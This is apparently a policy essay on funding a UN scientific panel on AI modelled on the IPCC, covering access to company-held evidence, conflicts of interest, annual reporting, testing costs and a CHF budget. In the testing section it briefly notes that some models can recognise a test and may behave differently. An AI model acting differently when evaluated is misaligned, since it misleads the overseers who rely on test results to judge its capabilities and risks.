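The UN's review in 2027 gives governments a chance to change how they pay for the AI panel. The IPCC is the obvious model, and people have proposed copying it for AI since at least 2023. Their proposals cover independence in much more detail than funding.

### What the proposals assume about money

In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to agree on the technology's risks and benefits. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Bengio was a co-author. They raised the main objections themselves:

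- There was little research on the risks of advanced AI for such a body to assess. The IPCC's latest volume on physical science drew on 14,000 papers.
- Governments might politicise the work, and AI had no established discipline like climate science to resist them.
- AI might change too fast for a formal commission, so smaller and less official panels might do better.

To make up for the missing research, they suggested that the commission hold conferences and publish research agendas. Their description of the commission doesn't include cost estimates for any of this.

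That October, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) did briefly address cost. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that a panel with a narrow scope and no research of its own would be "cheap to run". They expected companies to start sharing information with it before any law required them to.

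Eight days later the two men and five others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They wanted a "stable funding base" that would leave the panel free to reach its own conclusions, but left long-term funding for further discussion. They also wanted the panel to advance new benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, and to help produce measures where none existed. That work is research, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of a cheap panel that does none.

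The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on future assessments treated funding mainly as something the host would provide, and listed weaker funding as a disadvantage of the International Science Council.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed that an existing institution, the leading AI research conference NeurIPS, lead the work of building scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. An assessment based there would save on travel, because many of the experts go anyway. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks it can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. The comparison is weak because the conference can send a paper to someone else if a reviewer has a conflict, but it can't replace its main sponsors so easily.

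Early in 2026 a journalist asked UN Secretary-General Guterres how an organisation with no money would support the AI panel. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Three governments and a philanthropy had helped by July, so he was right about the first report, but it is unclear whether they will still be paying for the fifth.

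Recent critics worry more about political pressure than about funding. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes an IPCC-like structure as appealing. But participants noted that the consensus rule exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk, and that AI developers have similar incentives. Tucker and colleagues see line-by-line approval, rather than funding, as the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence. Approval and funding are linked, though, because the same governments approve both the summaries and the budget.

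Suleyman and Schmidt's claim that an AI panel would be cheap depends on whether four conditions that keep the IPCC's costs down also hold for AI. For the IPCC, other institutions fund and publish the evidence, employers lend their experts, governments can wait years for a report, and authors can assess the evidence just by reading it.

### Evidence that companies own

The IPCC can draw on publicly funded research, most of it published. In AI, companies fund the work, and they produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, according to the AI panel's preliminary report, published by the United Nations. An assessment stays cheap because it doesn't have to pay for the models or the research, but the companies can decide how much to reveal. According to the same report, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and companies largely design the methods by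 which they are evaluated.

The report describes a technique in which researchers train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. If the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) private, outsiders can't check the result unless the developer gives them deeper access. An assessment can still report the developer's claim and add that nobody else has verified it, which costs nothing but doesn't help a government much.

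Plenty of evidence about AI is public. Anyone with suitable hardware can study a model whose weights are available to download. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and the NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. The public evidence has gaps in what matters most for risk, such as how the most capable closed models behave and what people use them for. Bommasani calls the evidence on uses "very minimal", and much of what exists is in company records.

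More money would not give the assessors access to those records. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness. Almost three years later, the AI panel reported that assurance of safety still depends largely on developers' goodwill. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends a neutral centre through which companies would share information about risks. That could help them warn each other quickly, but an international assessment would benefit only if its authors could use the information too. Laws that require disclosure would probably improve an assessment more than doubling its budget would.

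Governments can cut public funding, as the United States has done with climate work. But a government that stops paying for climate research doesn't take back the data it has already published.

### Experts who work for AI companies

If an author costs a university CHF 100,000 a year to employ, lending the IPCC 15 per cent of their time amounts to donating CHF 15,000 a year. Senior researchers at leading AI companies can easily cost five times as much, which would raise the donation to CHF 75,000. The companies can afford this, and more than 2,600 people applied for the AI panel's 40 unpaid places, so finding authors isn't the difficulty.

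The difficulty is that an AI company may sell the product that a chapter is about. A university gains some prestige when its staff write for the IPCC, but it rarely has much at stake in a particular finding. Oweke counted four employees of big American technology companies on the AI panel, and says some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Members serve in a personal capacity, but that doesn't release them from confidentiality agreements or protect their careers at the company.

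Excluding company employees would remove only the most visible conflicts. Professors may hold shares in AI companies, consult for them, or depend on them for grants and computing power. Declarations of interest can reveal these ties, and international bodies handle them in different ways. Tucker and colleagues compare three:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database.
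- The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

The IPCC keeps its authors' conflict-of-interest forms private. This is easier to defend for 664 authors with hundreds of employers than it would be for 40 people assessing an industry that employs several of them. Publishing 40 forms online would cost almost nothing. Some good candidates would object to the loss of privacy, but people who want to advise every government on AI should probably accept it.

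United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific consensus bodies use private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. One way to do this would be to let company researchers submit evidence and review drafts but not write the findings, and to publish their comments and the replies. However, the best of them might not take part without the credit of authorship, and authors from outside the companies might misjudge systems they have never worked on. Hiring people who have recently left a company would help, provided they have sold their shares.

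Another drawback is that an assessment would take researchers away from their own work. Ho and colleagues doubt that a separate idea, an international project for AI safety research, would justify diverting safety researchers from leading companies. An assessment would take up only part of their time, but the people best qualified to write it are often those whose research is most urgent.

### A report every year

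The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from October 2015 to March 2023. An AI assessment on the same schedule would have begun more than two years before OpenAI released its first GPT language model, in June 2018, and ended in the month it released GPT-4. Leading developers now release new models every few months.

The AI panel's report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would grow by these amounts:

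| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years | about 1,250 times | about 260,000 times |

A six-year extrapolation of this kind is not reliable, but even the one-year figures are worrying, because a government reading an 11-month-old report could be badly wrong about what current systems can do.

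The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that the UN's AI panel have working groups that report every six months, with extra reports when events require them. Faster reporting means less checking, and Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual report.

Two reviews of the IPCC's usual length would take 16 weeks of the year. Authors also need time to answer comments, so a yearly report can include at most one full review.

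Working faster also removes the quiet years after drafting ends, when the IPCC spends much less on author meetings. A body that publishes every year has to pay for meetings and staff continuously, and its authors never get a break.

Some subjects need a slower report anyway. On jobs, for example, the AI panel cites a finding of a roughly 15 per cent relative fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. Economists could take years to work out why the results differ. A short annual report on capabilities and risks, with a longer volume on social and economic effects every three or four years, would suit the evidence better than one schedule for everything.

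### Reading results or testing models

An AI assessment could rely on published results, as the IPCC does. A body that tested models itself would cost much more. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million in start-up money to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is about CHF 110 million, 16 times what the Trust Fund spent in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the £100 million was not an annual budget and the institute does research as well as testing.

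Testing requires skilled staff, a lot of computing power and secure premises. The AI panel's report explains why the work never ends:

- Leading models already get nearly perfect scores on many tests, which then can't distinguish a good model from a better one.
- A model may have memorised published answers during training, so testers increasingly keep their questions private.
- Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.
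- Tests in which a model has to carry out a task in a working environment cost more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.

Private test questions are a particular problem for assessors who only read reported results, because they can see the score but can't judge whether the test was any good.

The cheapest solution is to let national institutes do the testing and have the international body assess their results, much as the IPCC relies on national weather agencies. But few countries have such an institute, and those institutes usually need the developer's cooperation. If the results came mainly from one or two governments, other governments might distrust them.

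An international testing unit would be more widely trusted, but it would have to assess its own work. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to stay out of primary research partly to avoid that conflict. A reasonable compromise would be a small fund that the assessors could use to pay an independent laboratory to repeat a few very important results. This would not give them access to closed models, but they could check some claims about open ones.

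### A yearly budget at IPCC rates

Suppose an assessment has 80 authors, half of whom need funded travel, and they meet three times a year. The budget below uses the IPCC's standard rates for travel and author meetings. The other assumptions are:

- The secretariat has eight people at CHF 150,000 each, since international staff in a city such as Geneva cost more than the CHF 100,000 assumed for authors.
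- A hosted unit costs about as much as Japan now pays for the inventories unit.
- Publishing and translation cost what the IPCC budgeted for 2025, a year with few reports.
- The body saves a fifth of its running costs each year, so that after five years it has a year's spending in reserve.

| Item | Calculation | CHF a year |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3 meetings × 40 journeys × 4,000 | 480,000 |
| Meeting costs | 17% of travel | 81,600 |
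| Secretariat | 8 × 150,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Hosted unit | – | 1,000,000 |
| Publishing and translation | – | 200,000 |
| Running costs | – | 2,961,600 |
| Saving for the reserve | 20% of running costs | 592,320 |
| Total | – | 3,553,920 |

The three meetings cost CHF 561,600, only 16 per cent of the total, while staff account for 62 per cent. So unlike the IPCC, this body could not save much by meeting online.

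If a government hosts the unit and pays for it directly, the cash needed falls to about CHF 2.6 million a year. The reserve should still be large enough to cover the unit, because the host might withdraw.

More ambitious versions cost more:

| Change to the basic budget | Added cost (CHF million a year) | New total (CHF million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments approve a summary at a four-day session | 0.8 | 4.3 |
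| Authors receive pay at CHF 100,000 per person-year | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Authors receive pay at CHF 500,000 per person-year | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| The body has a small testing unit | 11.0 | 14.6 |

The pay rows are based on each author giving a quarter of their time, which comes to 20 person-years. This share is higher than the 15 per cent used earlier for IPCC authors because a yearly report leaves no quiet periods. The testing unit costs a tenth of what Britain initially gave its taskforce. None of these totals includes a larger reserve.

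The secretariat and testing figures are guesses. Doubling the secretariat would raise the basic total to CHF 5.0 million, but the order of the options would hardly change. Compensating universities for their authors' time is affordable, while matching company salaries would cost almost three times as much as everything else in the basic budget. A body that wants company researchers should therefore not compete on pay. It can offer them some influence over what governments believe about AI, but that influence is also why it should be careful about whom it appoints.

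Together, the four changes would bring the total to about CHF 25 million a year, counting only the higher rate of pay. That is less than a quarter of the start-up money Britain gave one institute. Governments can afford any of these versions, so the harder problem is getting them to pay reliably without letting them or the companies control the result.

### Several hosts and a reserve

Working Group III lost nine of its ten staff when one government changed its mind. Having two governments each pay half the cost of the AI unit would reduce that risk. If one left, the body would have to find CHF 500,000 a year, and a full reserve of CHF 3.0 million would cover that for almost six years. If a single host paid the whole cost and left, the same reserve would last about three years.

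Each additional host makes the unit harder to manage. If companies share confidential information, a second office is another place it can leak from. Two hosts of similar size seem about right. They should be governments that are unlikely to leave at the same time, which may matter more than the number of hosts.

A reserve gives donors time to respond to a cut, as it did in 2017, but it can also make them complacent, as it may have done in 2025. It could help to publish a minimum balance and appeal to donors as soon as the reserve fell below it.

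An AI body inside the UN should keep its reserve in a separate fund that isn't subject to the UN's rules on returning unspent money.

### Pledges and dues

The body can't hire good staff by relying on money that might arrive in December. Pledges covering three or four years, like the one France made in 2018, would let it offer proper contracts.

The French and Danish pledges to the IPCC ran out in the same year, so an AI body should ask donors for pledges that end in different years. It would also need to accept annual gifts from governments that can't commit for longer.

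Dues would spread the cost more widely. Under the limits in the IPCC's old draft scale, the largest contributor to the basic AI budget would owe 25 per cent, or about CHF 890,000, and the smallest would owe CHF 355. If the largest refused to pay and everyone else paid in full, the body would receive CHF 2.67 million, about CHF 300,000 less than its running costs. A full reserve would cover that shortfall for ten years.

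But members who have to pay will expect a say, and the IPCC's members have failed to adopt a scale of contributions since 1996. The United States objects to the AI panel itself, so it is unlikely to agree to pay dues. Paying for more of the AI panel's staff from the UN's regular budget would avoid a new negotiation over a scale, but would leave the panel more exposed to the UN's shortage of cash.

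A scale that charged countries by how much AI they build would make the funding more fragile, though it sounds fairer. The AI panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, so the US government would owe most of the money.

### Company money

AI companies could easily pay the whole basic budget, and there is a reasonable argument that those who create a risk should pay to have it assessed. The UN General Assembly has left the AI panel free to accept their donations.

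A cap on contributions would limit the influence of any one company. A cap of 5 per cent of the basic budget would be about CHF 178,000. But several companies with similar interests could together still supply a large share, so the body would also need a limit on the total from companies.

Governments could instead tax AI companies and pass the money to the assessment body without conditions, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its funding. This would require legislation, and governments might well spend the revenue on something else.

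Refusing all company money is probably best for a body this small. It needs only a few million francs, and critics would bring up company donations whenever a finding favoured the industry. The ban would have to cover more than AI developers, or it would miss donors like those in Ahmed's report, who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A sensible test is whether a donor would gain or lose a lot of money if governments acted on the assessment.

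Companies can also give in kind, such as free computing power or early access to a model, and can withdraw this support if they dislike a result. Assessors may need the access, so they can't refuse it as easily as they could refuse cash. They should at least publish what they receive and on what terms.

### Keeping the budget out of disputes over content

The IPCC's dispute over report dates nearly left it without authority to spend its money in 2027. The AI panel avoids some of this risk because governments don't approve its text and it has to report every year. Governments could reduce the risk further by approving a three-year budget when they appoint the members, and by letting the old budget continue if they can't agree on a new one.

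Governments would then have less control over spending from year to year, and some might give less as a result. Developing countries already wanted more say in the AI panel than they got, according to Oweke. Annual audits and the co-chairs' appearances before the General Assembly would address some of these concerns. A rule that carries the budget over automatically could also keep a bad assessment going for too long, so the rule should expire after a year or two.

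These rules would not protect the AI panel at the review in 2027. The General Assembly's resolution addresses the panel's future in the same clause as that of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. A dispute over the Dialogue could therefore delay a decision on the panel, even if no government objected to the panel's science. The Assembly could avoid this by deciding on them separately.
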